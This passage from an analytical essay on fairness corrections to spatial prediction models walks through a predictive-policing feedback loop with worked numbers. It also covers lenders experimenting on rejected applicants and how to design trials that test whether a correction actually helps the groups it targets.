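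These estimates are rough. The register has no credit scores, which are among the most important factors in a lending decision, and every lender uses its own rules. The estimates also cover only people who applied, so they miss families who never tried because they expected a rejection. Help with debt payments may end before the debt is paid off. But the approach has a clear advantage over moving loans between districts, because it changes the applicant's finances instead of the lender's cut-off, and a larger down payment leaves the borrower with a smaller debt.

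### When decisions create the data

Saxena and colleagues agree that correcting a model is no substitute for changing policy. In reply to the structural view, they argue that models also change cities, so a bad model can make the inequality worse while reform is under way. They call technical fairness a "necessary containment mechanism". The geographer Edward Soja similarly argued that society shapes places and places in turn shape society.

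Predictive policing shows how this can happen. Police departments use software trained on past records to forecast where crime will occur. Officers have tended to patrol non-white areas more heavily, and they record more crime where they patrol. Saxena and colleagues cite 2018 research by Danielle Ensign and colleagues on the resulting feedback loop, in which patrols produce records that lead to more patrols.

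Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but because of where police patrolled in the past, they have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each week, software sends 80 of the department's 100 patrols to the district with more recorded crime and 20 to the other, and each patrol records one incident wherever it goes. The totals are 140 and 60 after one week. After ten weeks they are 860 and 240, so the first district appears to have about 3.6 times as much crime.

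An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the patrols produce the data used to check the forecast. By the tenth week, a forecast based on the files puts 78% of new incidents in the first district, and 80% of the following week's records come from there, so the forecast looks accurate. Calibrating scores to recorded crime in each zone, as the fair KD-tree would, could preserve the error.

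The department could find the mistake by dividing recorded incidents by patrols, since patrols in both districts record one incident each. Real patrols are less uniform, so Saxena and colleagues recommend exploration, which means deliberately collecting data from neglected places. The department could spread a fifth of its patrols evenly across the districts, regardless of the forecast, and compare what they find. Victims' reports also weaken the loop, because they do not depend on where officers are.

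Lending has a similar loop, because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the lender in East approves a random 5% of the 600 applicants it would otherwise reject, which gives it 30 loans. If 21 are repaid, the lender has good evidence that its scores in East are too low. But the other nine borrowers have defaulted, and they bear some of the losses from the experiment. A lender that experiments this way should therefore offer them easier terms or cancel some of their debt.

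The feedback loop is a good answer to the claim that correcting a model only treats a symptom, but it applies only where a model's decisions affect its future data. It is a stronger argument for exploration than for the other corrections in this section. No study of the fair KD-tree has followed a city over time, and a lender cannot learn whom it has wrongly rejected just by smoothing today's approval rates. Where the model is accurate and applicants lack savings, the structural view is more convincing.

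### What a test of benefit would have to measure

Saxena and colleagues ask researchers to compare gaps by protected group before and after a correction and to report any loss of accuracy. This is a sensible minimum, but the invented lenders show that researchers would also have to compare groups within districts and count how many members of each group gain and lose a favourable decision. The counts would reveal whether a lender had closed the gap by rejecting more people in West. Researchers would need recorded race or income for these checks, not estimates based on addresses.

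They would then have to follow people after the decision. For a mortgage, they would check whether new borrowers keep their homes and on what terms. For a ride discount, they would ask riders about their income and whether they could make trips they had previously gone without.

The comparison should include a simple alternative, such as the flat $5 discount or a direct correction by race, and give every option the same budget. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studies software that flags students who may need help, and judges corrections by how they redistribute limited support among student groups. It treats a fairness gain as infeasible if staff would have to help substantially more students than they can.

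The strongest design would correct the model in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and leave it unchanged in others. The trial would have to be large. If group B's approval rate is 43%, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48% would require about 1,550 group B applicants in each half of the trial, assuming independent outcomes. With 50 of these applicants per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same neighbourhood, each half would need about 5,400 applicants, or 107 neighbourhoods.

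The trial would also have to last long enough for feedback to appear, which for lending means years of repayment records. People move during that time, so researchers would have to track the original applicants as well as the places. A neighbourhood's approval rate can rise simply because richer people have moved in.
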